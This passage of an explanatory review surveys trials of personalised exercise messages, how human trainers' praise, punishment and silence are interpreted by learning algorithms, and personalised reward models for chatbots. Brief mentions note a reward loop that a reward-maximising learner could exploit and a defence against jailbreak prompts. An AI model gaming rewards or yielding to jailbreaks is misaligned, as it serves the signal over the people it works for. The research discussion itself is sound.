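| Weekly mood question | 3,480 | 3,616 | 3.9% |

The first group had a large increase, but it started lowest and finished only 46 steps a day above the random group. The starting differences were not statistically significant, so they were probably due to chance. If some people in the first group joined during an unusually inactive period, their steps would have risen anyway as they returned to normal.

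The first group also received more messages, about 1.85 a day compared with about 1.56 in the random group, counting both feedback and motivational messages. The program had the option of sending no message, but used it much less often than the random procedure did. Imai and Li's baseline, described earlier, would have removed this difference by giving the random group the same number and mix of messages.

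A much larger trial gave each of its message groups the same number of messages. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups. One received no messages from the study. The other three received one message a day, in the morning or afternoon, on one of six themes, such as planning, the benefits of walking, or exercising with others. The researchers chose the themes and times in three ways:

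- at random
- by a fixed rule, based on each person's answers to a survey about what stopped them exercising and when they wanted messages
- by a program that learned which messages led to more steps over the next 24 hours

The table gives the differences in how much each group's average daily steps changed from the month before the trial.

| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned compared with no messages | +296 | +210 |
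| Learned compared with random | +218 | +147 |
| Learned compared with survey rule | +238 | +135 |
| Survey rule compared with random | −20 | +12 |
| Random compared with no messages | +78 | +63 |

In the first month, the learned messages beat every alternative by margins too large to put down to chance, which is the best evidence in their favour. But Lee and colleagues had chosen the second month for their main test, and by then the advantages over random messages and the survey rule were no longer statistically significant. The 147-step advantage over random messages is compatible with anything from a loss of about 15 steps to a gain of about 310. The benefit may have faded, or it may have continued but been too small for the trial to confirm.

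The analysis also covered only 7,711 people, 57% of those enrolled, although Lee and colleagues report 68%. Some of the others had withdrawn, some had too little step data, and some turned out to be ineligible. More people withdrew from the group without messages than from any other, so comparisons among the three groups that received messages are more trustworthy than comparisons with the group that received none.

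The survey rule is the clearest test of tailoring messages to what people say about themselves, and people in this group walked no more than those who got random messages. The rule sent more messages about planning, for example, to someone who scored low on planning. One reason for the result may be that the rule often chose messages about using nearby places to walk, which users rated lowest. Their comments suggest that these messages were based on wrong assumptions about where they lived. Another reason may be that the rule stayed the same for 60 days. In the exit survey, 24.5% of the group rated the customisation and relevance of their messages favourably, compared with 26.7% of the random group and 37% of the learned group. These ratings are rough, since 10.8% of those who received no messages also answered favourably.

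The learned program was less individual than its results might suggest. Like the toothbrushing app described earlier, it used one model for everyone, updated weekly with all participants' data. Compared with the random group, it made two changes that a designer could make for everyone. It sent 10% more messages about people's ability to exercise, the best-rated theme, and 7% more in the later time slot, which worked better across all themes.

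People's earlier step counts, weight and age influenced the program's predictions most. Earlier step counts would help to predict the result even if the same message were best for everyone, because the program was predicting the percentage change in someone's steps, and an extra 500 steps is a much larger percentage for someone who normally walks 2,000 than for someone who walks 7,000. The influence of earlier step counts is therefore not enough to show that different people needed different messages.

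It is also unclear how much the program tailored its messages, because Lee and colleagues give conflicting figures for how often it ignored its predictions and chose a message at random. Their formula gives 70% to 80% of the time, but they explain it as 20% to 30%. If the higher figure is right, the trial may have underestimated what the program could do.

Other large trials have no group that receives generic messages. *NudgeRank* (2024) reports that 84,764 users of a health app who received personalised messages for 12 weeks walked 6.17% more than users who received none. People who opened more messages walked more, but active people may be more interested in messages about activity.

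Trials now under way or planned would answer part of the question. According to Decentrialz's *Testing Responses of Young Adults to Intervention Messages for Promoting Physical Activity*, the University of Michigan is recruiting 360 young adults to compare messages chosen by a person-specific rule with the same messages sent at random and with no messages. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a plan to follow 150 heart patients, half of them with a personalised program, for about 36 weeks, which is long enough to see whether early gains last. Neither description includes a group that receives the best single message.

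### A trial that would settle the question

A decisive trial of a tutor's encouragement would need four groups. All would receive the same lessons and the same information about their mistakes, and only the encouragement would differ.

| Group | Encouragement | What the comparison with the tailored group would show |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Whether tailored encouragement helps at all |
| Best shared | The message that worked best on average in an earlier trial | Whether tailoring is worth the trouble |
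| Borrowed | The messages that the program chose for another, randomly matched learner | Whether it matters that the messages suit this learner |
| Tailored | The messages that the program chose for this learner | |

The borrowed group would hear the same mix of messages as the tailored group, with the same variety and repetition. If the two groups did equally well, any advantage over plain lessons would have to come from the encouragement itself or its variety.

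The tutor would need several sessions to learn about each person before the comparison began. Some of the encouragement should follow correct answers, so that the trial tests reinforcement as well as help after mistakes. The main outcome should be a test taken without the tutor a few weeks later, marked by someone who doesn't know which group the learner was in. Smiles, ratings and the program's own measures could help explain the result. The analysis should include everyone the researchers assigned to a group, even those who made no mistakes or dropped out.

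Such a trial would have to be large, because tailoring can add only the difference between the right message for each person and the best shared one. Suppose there are two messages, and let D be how much more a person learns from the first than from the second. D varies between people in a bell-shaped curve with average m, which is zero or positive, and standard deviation s. A tutor that knew everyone's D would improve on the best shared message by

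gain = E[max(D, 0)] − m

where E is the average over everyone. The table measures everything in standard deviations of the final test score, and gives the number of learners each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% threshold.

| Average difference between the messages (m) | Spread between people (s) | Gain from perfect tailoring | Learners needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
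| 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | about 390 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.08 | about 2,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | about 9,000 |

In the last row, people differ considerably, but tailoring hardly helps because one message is so much better on average. A real tutor would gain less than these figures in every case because it would sometimes misjudge a person. A study comparing groups of 11 or 12, like those who worked with Baxter, can reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more.

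Apps can already recruit on this scale. Lee and colleagues analysed about 1,900 people in each group, enough to detect a gain of about 0.09. A robot that teaches one person at a time could be tested with fewer learners by using the repeated blocks described earlier, with tailored encouragement in some and the best shared message in others. Each learner's results would be compared with their own, so differences in ability between learners would no longer hide a small effect.

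## Whether people mean the same thing by the feedback they give a machine

The designer of a machine that people train has to decide what "good", "bad" and silence each mean. If trainers use these responses differently, a single interpretation will be wrong for some of them. Designers of many early systems avoided the question by treating a person's reward as a number attached to whatever the machine had just done, like points in a game.

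In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Trainers could send rewards between −1 and 1 and attach a reward to a particular object. The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, which made sense only as a hint to pick it up next. Sophie's program couldn't use the hint because it treated every reward as a judgement of the current situation.

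About 70% of the rewards were positive, and most people favoured praise from the start, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. People also gave more rewards per action as training went on, whereas Akalin and Loutfi reported that trainers usually give fewer. Thomaz and colleagues think people became more generous once they saw that their feedback was working.

Most of these habits were common to the group, so a designer could accommodate them with one change for everybody, such as a separate button for hints. But people differed in how they used object rewards. For eight of them, fewer than half of these rewards concerned the object Sophie had just used.

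### What trainers mean by silence

The evidence is stronger that trainers differ in when they stay silent. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 places around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

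*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) gives a fuller account and adds experiments with paid online workers. It sorts training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the dog's right moves and more than half of its wrong ones. The last column of the table combines the three largest experiments with paid workers, some of whom trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog.

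| Strategy | Usual response to a right move | Usual response to a wrong move | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The volunteers and the paid workers behaved very differently. Loftin and colleagues recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training groups, and many dog trainers reward success and ignore failure. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to use the reward-focused strategy. The learner's appearance made no significant difference.

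The categories make trainers look more distinct than they are, since someone who punishes 51% of wrong moves counts as balanced and someone who punishes 49% counts as reward-focused. But when strategies differ widely, silence can suggest a wrong move from one trainer and a right move from another. Suppose that Trainer A praises 90% of right moves and punishes 10% of wrong ones, while Trainer B praises 10% of right moves and punishes 90% of wrong ones. Neither praises wrong moves or punishes right ones, and the dog has four possible moves, so a random move has a 25% chance of being right.

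| | Trainer A | Trainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Silent after a right move | 10% | 90% |
| Silent after a wrong move | 90% | 10% |
| What silence suggests | Wrong, by 9 to 1 | Right, by 9 to 1 |
| Chance that the move was right, given silence | 3.6% | 75% |

This is a crossover, because after silence the dog should try something else if A is training it but repeat the move if B is. A program that treated A's silence as if it came from B would grow more confident in its mistakes. If half of all trainers were like A and half like B, the best single rule for everyone would be to ignore silence. But praise and punishment mean the same thing from both trainers, so only silence needs to be interpreted differently for each.

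Mistakes by the trainer make silence less informative. If a trainer misjudges a share e of moves, then

P(silence after a right move) = (1 − e) × s₁ + e × s₂

P(silence after a wrong move) = e × s₁ + (1 − e) × s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are how often the trainer stays silent after moves they believe are right and wrong, respectively. The volunteers' rewards and punishments were mistaken about 8.5% of the time. At that error rate, A would be about 5 times as likely to stay silent after a wrong move as after a right one, rather than 9 times.

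### Inferring a trainer's strategy

Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on this model. The first, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), keeps a probability for each possible move in each situation. After every response, it raises the probability of the moves that would make that response likely. The designer has to specify how often the trainer stays silent.

The second, I-SABL, infers this from the session itself. Once praise has shown that "left" is right for a particular rat, the program can count how often the trainer punished the other moves it had tried there. A single silence after a known mistake is nine times as likely to come from a trainer like A as from a balanced trainer who punishes 90% of mistakes. The program can therefore identify extreme strategies quickly, but it would need many more observations to distinguish a trainer who ignores 60% of mistakes from one who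 ignores 40%.

The volunteers tested these algorithms against two others that averaged feedback as a number, with +1 for reward and −1 for punishment.

| Study | Algorithm | Treatment of silence | Sessions in which the dog learned every right move |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SABL | Ignored | 53% |
| First | Numerical | Ignored | 17% |
| First | Numerical | Counted as 0 | 19% |
| Second | SABL | Ignored | 23% |
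| Second | I-SABL | Inferred from the session | 50% |

SABL's large lead in the first study came from how it used explicit feedback, not from knowing each trainer's strategy. It treated praise as evidence about which move was right, and counted only the last response to each move, which let trainers correct a slip. The researchers had set it to assume that every trainer was balanced, so it learned nothing from silence.

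The second study is the one that tests adapting to the trainer, and in it I-SABL more than doubled SABL's success rate. I-SABL was no faster than SABL at getting the first half or three quarters of the moves right, presumably because it can't infer the trainer's strategy until it has learned some right moves. Only 26 people completed a session in this study, and nobody compared I-SABL with the numerical algorithms.

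SABL fell from 53% in the first study to 23% in the second. Loftin and colleagues attribute this to the trainers, since all but four people in the second study had some experience of training dogs. More of them rewarded success and gave no feedback on failure, so SABL missed more of the information in their responses.

But a designer could also have set SABL to assume that everyone was reward-focused. Loftin and colleagues tried this only with simulated trainers, who taught a program to reach a goal on a grid. The reward-focused and punishment-focused trainers had the same rates of silence as A and B above, and a 5% error rate. The table shows the average number of steps the program took to identify the right behaviour.

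| Simulated trainer | Strategy inferred (I-SABL) | Everyone assumed balanced | Everyone assumed reward-focused | Everyone assumed punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much inferring each trainer's strategy improves on a good shared assumption. With the volunteers' mix of balanced and reward-focused trainers, the program averages 108 steps when it assumes everyone is balanced, 66 when it assumes everyone is reward-focused, and 58 when it infers each trainer's strategy. So more than four fifths of the improvement comes from choosing the better shared assumption. With the paid workers' mix, the better shared assumption is that everyone is balanced, which averages 59 steps, compared with 47 for inference.

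The margins of error on the simulated results range from about 9 to 28 steps, so the small differences may not be real. The averages also leave out punishment-focused trainers, who are rare, but a program that treated everyone as reward-focused would usually learn nothing from them. I-SABL's main advantage may be that it works with these trainers and doesn't require its designer to know in advance what kind of people will use it.

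Some trainers also change strategy during a session. In the first volunteer study, about 15% of sessions fell into a different category in the second half, most often because a reward-focused trainer had begun to punish mistakes. As the dog improved, another trainer began to reward only a random selection of correct moves, so silence no longer meant "wrong". I-SABL cannot represent such changes because it assumes that each trainer uses one strategy for the whole session.

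### Habits that trainers share

Two people may also give different feedback because they are teaching different learners. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, the dog did badly, fairly well or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but slow route. The table shows how people rated the first step of that route, on a scale from −50 to 50.

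| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: walked through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Fair: took the slow route | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: took the shortest route | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had been bad tended to praise the same step that everyone else tended to criticise. The researchers had assigned people to the groups, so personality did not explain the difference. However, a program that compared these trainers without allowing for their dogs' histories might classify some as generous and others as strict.

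MacGlashan and colleagues responded with a better common model rather than a personal one. Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as a judgement of how much better or worse an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

A = Q − V

Q is the value of taking the action, and V is the value of carrying on as usual. Suppose the bad route is worth 2, the slow route 6 and the shortest route 10. Taking the slow route then scores 6 − 2 = +4 for a bad dog, 6 − 6 = 0 for a fair one and 6 − 10 = −4 for a good one. The signs are right for the bad and good dogs, but a score of 0 doesn't explain why people criticised a fair dog for doing what it had done before. They may have expected it to improve.

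A robot using COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, an older method that learns a fixed value for each action, the robot learned only the three simpler ones. But the trainer was a co-author of the COACH paper and knew how to use the algorithm well, so this doesn't show how well COACH would work for people in general.

Trainers also tend to use reward and punishment to show whether an action was right, rather than as something for the learner to accumulate. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to teach dogs to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. Each person rated 24 single moves, from −1 for a mild shock to +1 for treats. Six of the moves formed a loop, up the path and back through the garden. The ratings for these six moves added up to more than zero for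 36 of the 39 people, and the average total was 1.2. A dog trying to get as much reward as possible could therefore keep walking the loop and never enter the house.

The trainers didn't seem to expect this, although 92% of them said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. By their feedback, they seem to have meant "that was right" or "that was wrong". In a second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days, and 24 of them still gave more reward than punishment for the loop. Again, a designer could fix the problem for everyone by treating praise as information about the action instead of as points to collect.

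Ho and colleagues found that trainers who shared this habit still differed. One group of 17 mostly praised moves towards the house, while another 17 praised any move that kept the dog on the path, even away from the door. The two groups gave opposite feedback on the same move, so a program that treated all praise as "go this way" would be wrong about the second group. But each person rated each move only once, and clustering can produce groups from noise. A second set of ratings from the same people would show whether the difference lasts.

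### How far to trust each trainer

Trainers who mean the same thing by their feedback can still make mistakes at different rates. In Loftin and colleagues' experiments, about 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit feedback was mistaken, compared with 3.4% in the largest group of paid workers. Some volunteers said they had pressed the wrong button or responded too late.

For a machine with only one trainer, this matters less than a difference in the meaning of silence. Someone who is right 70% of the time still points the machine in the right direction on average, only more slowly than someone who is right 95% of the time. Reliability matters more when trainers disagree. Suppose that a trainer who is right 95% of the time calls an action good, and two who are right 70% of the time call it bad. If their errors are independent and the action was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, the odds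 that it is good are

(0.95/0.05) ÷ (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 3.5 to 1

A majority vote would reject the action, although it has about a 78% chance of being good. The developer can still use one reward model for everyone, but should give the first trainer's feedback more weight.

It is less clear how to measure reliability, and Lindner and El-Assady list as an open question how far a system can trust an individual user. A trainer who disagrees with the majority isn't necessarily careless, since people may want different things. Developers can check trainers with some questions that have known answers, but a trainer may be reliable on those and unreliable on others.

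Being good at a task also doesn't guarantee being good at teaching it. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, used programs as both trainers and learners in a simulated table-cleaning task. The program with the highest score had specialised in the shorter of two ways to clean the table and had never encountered some situations. A program with a lower score but experience of both ways was a better teacher. Human teachers may differ from programs, but the result suggests that a trainer's reliability can depend on the situation. If so, a single reliability figure for each person is too simple.

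### Faces, gestures and clicks

Facial expressions seem likely to need personal interpretation, since a smile can mean satisfaction, amusement or frustration. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested how well using the same interpretation for everyone works. The researchers filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for collecting a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care, but nobody asked them to teach it. People in earlier experiments knew they were supposed to teach with their faces, which may have made their expressions clearer.

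The researchers used the films to train a single model for all viewers, which predicted from a person's face and head movements which of the three events had just happened. They then tried it on ten new people while the taxi learned from their reactions. The taxi scored better than random driving with nine of the ten, and with seven its final estimate of the rewards led to the best driving. A shared model can therefore extract useful information from the faces of people it was not trained on.

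Cui and colleagues expect personal models to do better still, but they did not test this. They had only three short episodes from each person, which is probably too little to train one. People were not very good at the task either. Six of the researchers watched the films with the events disguised and tried to rank the three events by value. Five did better than chance, but only one by a statistically convincing margin.

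A machine can sometimes learn what a person's gestures mean without being told. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) gives the example of a robot that learns a user's hand signals. Suppose the robot repeatedly fetches one of ten tools at random, and the user wants only one of them. If the user makes one gesture about nine times out of ten and another about one time in ten, the rare gesture probably means "yes". The method needs the user's signals to depend on whether they are satisfied, not on which tool the robot brought. It also needs random actions to fail most of the time, because otherwise "yes" would not be rare.

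Treating rare signals as approval goes wrong when something unusually bad happens. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023), an account by two of the researchers, describes a dog that shakes with fear on the rare occasions when a lawnmower passes. A program following this rule would act to make the lawnmower pass more often. The researchers' improved version, IGL-P, distinguishes good, neutral and bad outcomes, using a few labelled examples to tell good from bad. It also allows the same signal to mean different things from different users, just as a wagging tail can show pleasure in a dog and anger in a cat.

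The researchers first tested IGL-P on clicks, using it to recommend images to Windows users. It earned as much positive feedback as a reward formula that Microsoft's engineers had refined over many years, and less negative feedback. They then tested it on data from Facebook news pages, whose readers use emoji reactions in different ways. Facebook's earlier formulas, which gave each reaction the same value for everybody, produced much better recommendations for some types of reader than for others. IGL-P gave consistently good recommendations to all types. This is good evidence against one fixed interpretation of clicks, but it supports tailoring by type of reader rather than by individual. Someone who uses the angry face differently from other readers of the same page could still be misunderstood.

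*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) gave the first mathematical guarantees for learning from feedback whose meaning depends on the context, which can include who the user is. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, extended them to conversations of several turns in which the user reacts only at the end. They prove that the total shortfall from the best possible behaviour grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), where T is the number of conversations. The limit on the average shortfall per conversation therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many conversations. Few individuals would supply that many, but the method can learn from all users together how a reaction's meaning depends on who gives it.

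Zhang and colleagues also assume that a user's reaction depends on the user, the final situation and whether the outcome was satisfactory, but not on how the system got there. The dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues casts doubt on this, because people judged the same step differently depending on what the dog had done before. A system that interprets signals differently for each user may still misread them if it ignores its history with that user.

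### Teaching people to give standard feedback

Developers can also reduce the differences by changing what they ask trainers to do. For language models, they now mostly ask people to compare two answers instead of rewarding and punishing the machine as it works. The trainer has to respond, so developers don't have to interpret silence, but people can still compare answers by different standards.

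Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people use the standard that the algorithm assumes. Participants compared pairs of short routes in a delivery game where a vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and earned 50 for reaching its destination. The better route could be the one that had collected more points so far (the points rule) or the one with fewer bad choices (the decisions rule). A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination can be better under the points rule but worse under the decisions rule.

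The researchers tried to get people to follow each rule more closely by showing them the relevant scores, training them to calculate the scores themselves, or changing the question. For the points rule, for example, they changed "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The table compares each group with people who had no such help.

| Method | Rule | People in the group | Did their choices fit the rule better? | Did the algorithm learn a better reward? |
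|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the scores | Points | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the scores | Decisions | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Points | 10 | Yes | No, it did worse |
| Training | Decisions | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Points | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Decisions | 10 | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Points | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Changing the question | Decisions | 9 | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes |

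Showing people the scores is impractical for real tasks because nobody knows them in advance. Training worked well in the same game, but the decisions rule did not carry over to a different one, probably because people found the calculations tiring. Changing the question is much easier, but its effects were small and hard to predict. In a further experiment with random events, a question meant to promote a third rule significantly moved people towards the decisions rule instead.

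Most groups were also very small, and the statistical tests counted each choice as a separate piece of evidence, even though one person could make up to 50. Ten people making 50 choices each provide less evidence than 500 people making one choice each, so the results are less certain than they look. The last two columns don't always match. Training for the points rule in the same game changed people's choices as intended, but the algorithm learned a worse reward from those choices.

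In the second game, people with no training fitted the decisions rule better than trained people fitted the points rule. A developer might therefore do better to choose the rule that people already tend to follow. Like COACH, the decisions rule rates an action against the alternatives rather than by the points it earns.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how well each group fitted a rule on average, not whether its members became more alike. They cite a 2025 study by Buyl and colleagues, which found that people who label answers for language models interpret the same written principles differently. Standard instructions therefore don't remove all the differences. They are also practical only for people who agree to act as trainers, not for users whose clicks or expressions a system interprets without asking them anything.

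### An experiment that would settle the question

The best test would have the same people train several learners on two days. The researchers would tell everyone what to teach, so differences in what people want could not affect the results. They would also script the learners' moves, so every trainer saw the same right and wrong moves in the same order.

The researchers would use the first day to estimate each trainer's habits. On the second day, they would try to work out from the trainers' responses which moves were right, using four methods:

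- ignoring silence
- the best shared interpretation of praise, punishment and silence
- a shared interpretation that also allows for how the learner has been behaving
- a personal interpretation based on the trainer's own first day

If the personal interpretation did no better than the third method, designers would need only a better shared model. Another group of trainers would have to respond to every move. If a shared interpretation worked as well for them as personal interpretation did for the others, a one-sentence instruction to respond to every move could replace the personal models.

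The trainers should be ordinary users, since Loftin and colleagues got such different results from dog trainers and paid workers. In the test, a hundred wrong moves would be enough to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, how often a trainer ignores mistakes. At one move every two seconds, a trainer could judge a hundred right moves and a hundred wrong ones in less than seven minutes.

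## Whether individual reward models predict and serve people better than a shared one

Two people who mean the same thing by their feedback may still want different answers from a chatbot. A shared reward model treats their choices as one person's, whereas individual models are meant to predict what each of them would choose.

### How a reward model learns from choices

To fit a reward model, developers usually use the choice formula given earlier, with everyone's reliability, β, set to 1. Written out for two answers, A and B, this is the Bradley-Terry model:

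P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Here P(A) is the chance that someone prefers A, and r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores. P(A) depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Developers train the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If many people have compared the same two answers, the predicted chance of choosing A ends up close to the share who chose it.

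That share may not describe anyone. The table gives invented figures for two populations, each split into a group with 60% of users and another with 40%.

| Population | Users | How often they choose A | Fitted lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite tastes | Larger group | 90% | 2.2 |
| Opposite tastes | Smaller group | 10% | −2.2 |
| Opposite tastes | Everyone pooled | 58% | 0.32 |
| Same direction | Larger group | 90% | 2.2 |
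| Same direction | Smaller group | 60% | 0.41 |
| Same direction | Everyone pooled | 78% | 1.27 |

When groups of users have opposite tastes, the pooled model predicts near indifference, although every user has a strong preference. A chatbot that always gave answer A would match its users' choices 58% of the time, compared with 90% for one that gave each group its favourite.

When both groups lean the same way, the pooled lead of 1.27 is also wrong for both. But everybody prefers A, so individual models would not serve anyone better.

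A shared model also cannot solve the problem by mixing its answers. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe a question where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the more popular answer disappoints 49% of people every time, while giving each answer in proportion to its popularity disappoints everyone about half the time.

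### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. Examples include who the rater is and whether the rater was told to choose the most helpful answer or the least harmful one.

In one hypothetical example, a chatbot advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A model trained on everyone's choices therefore learns to mention the grant less. This makes the answers slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the grant to afford college.

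Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, given unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, a pooled reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, an answer's average chance of beating the others. If 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, the pooled model ranks B first, because B's average chance of winning is 70% and A's is 60%, even though most raters prefer A.

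| Answer | Chance of beating A | Chance of beating B | Chance of beating C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The model puts B first, although most people prefer A to B. If the developers had left out C, which nobody ranks first, the model would have put A first. So its ranking of two answers depends on which other answers people compared.

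If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Raters who know how the system works therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out.

Their remedy keeps one shared model but has it estimate a range of scores for each answer. A wide range indicates possible disagreement. They tested the model on data that combined ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, and it detected where the two conflicted. Penalising answers with a wide range made the model much less likely to favour harmful replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to get round a chatbot's safety training. Developers can use this method to find where people disagree, but not to determine which answer a particular user wants.

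### Shared features with personal weights

In 2025 three teams proposed nearly the same way to predict what a particular user wants. One was Barreto and colleagues. The others were Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*. All three use the compromise described earlier, in which users share a reward's features but have their own weights:

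r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are an answer's scores on the shared features, and w₁, w₂ and so on are one person's weights. Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Answer A scores 3 for detail and 1 for warmth, while B scores 1 and 2. A user with weights of 1 and 0.5 gives A a reward of 3.5 and B a reward of 2, so the formula predicts an 82% chance of choosing A. A user with weights of −0.5 and 1 gives A a reward of −0.5 and B a reward of 1.5, so the predicted chance of choosing A is 12%.

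Training has two stages. The developers first fit the features and the raters' weights together, using choices labelled with an anonymous code for each rater. When a new user arrives, they keep the features fixed and fit only that person's weights. This second stage is an ordinary logistic regression, which can work with a few dozen choices when there are few weights to fit.

Raters don't have to explain their tastes, and nobody has to name the features in advance. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe the features their model had learned from simulated users. GPT-4's labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely resembled traits the researchers had given those users.

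### More raters or more choices from each

A model that fits its raters well may still fail with other people. Barreto and colleagues proved a limit on how far its average error on the training data can differ from its average error across the whole population. If m raters each judge n pairs, the limit depends mainly on

(W/n + B)/m

W measures how much the model's error varies across one person's choices, and B measures how much its average error varies across people. Collecting more choices from the same raters reduces only the W term. With ten raters, the B term is still B/10 even if each rater judges a million pairs.

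Suppose that errors lie on a scale from 0 to 1, that W is 0.1 and B is 0.01, and that the developers can collect 10,000 choices. If ten raters make 1,000 choices each, the expression equals 0.00101, and its square root, the typical discrepancy, is about 0.032. If 1,000 raters make ten choices each, the typical discrepancy is about 0.0045, roughly a seventh as large.

On this measure, the best plan is to collect each choice from a different rater. But one choice gives little information about a rater's weights, so a developer who wants to fit personal weights needs several from each rater.

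The theory also supports the earlier conclusion that a shared model needs less data when everybody has the same preferences.

### Tests on simulated users

Barreto and colleagues simulated their users so that they could control how much people disagreed. They measured 13 properties of each answer, such as its length, its number of adverbs, and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated user either liked or disliked each property, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different users. Some of these users judged about 61,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset. The researchers trained a small language model on these judgments without telling it what the 13 properties were, and tested it on 500 new users.

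After ten choices from a new user, the personal model predicted that person's other choices correctly about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both now old models, were given the same ten choices in their prompts and did no better than chance. The personal model's accuracy improved with the number of raters in the training data, as the theory predicts. Barreto and colleagues also used it to pick the best of up to 40 answers. Users preferred its pick to the shared model's more often as the number of candidates grew.

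The researchers also tried refitting the last layer of an ordinary shared model to each new user, but this gave no improvement. They concluded that a model trained without distinguishing between raters doesn't learn the features that separate them. But Bose and colleagues got good results with features built from the internal values of an ordinary reward model. Refitting the last layer may instead have failed because ten choices are too few to fit so many weights.

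These simulated users were ideal for the method because their preferences really were weighted sums of features, and they never made mistakes or changed their minds. They could also disagree far more than real people do. When each property appeals to exactly half the users, likes and dislikes cancel out, so no shared model can do better than guessing.

In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues replaced users with existing reward models trained on real people's choices, eight for one dataset and ten for another. The personal method used 50 choices from a reward model it had not trained on, and in most cases it matched or beat the shared model. But the reward models tended to rank answers similarly, so the researchers kept only pairs of answers on which at least three differed from the majority. The test therefore measures what personal weights add when opinion is divided, and leaves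 out questions on which nearly everyone wants the same answer.

### What a new user's choices can reveal

According to *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, personal rewards can be learned efficiently only if users differ in enough ways. Suppose every user gives equal weight to warmth and detail. Their choices then depend only on the sum of the two, so developers cannot tell how much of an answer's appeal comes from each. If some users care more about warmth and others more about detail, developers can use their choices to separate the effects of the two features.

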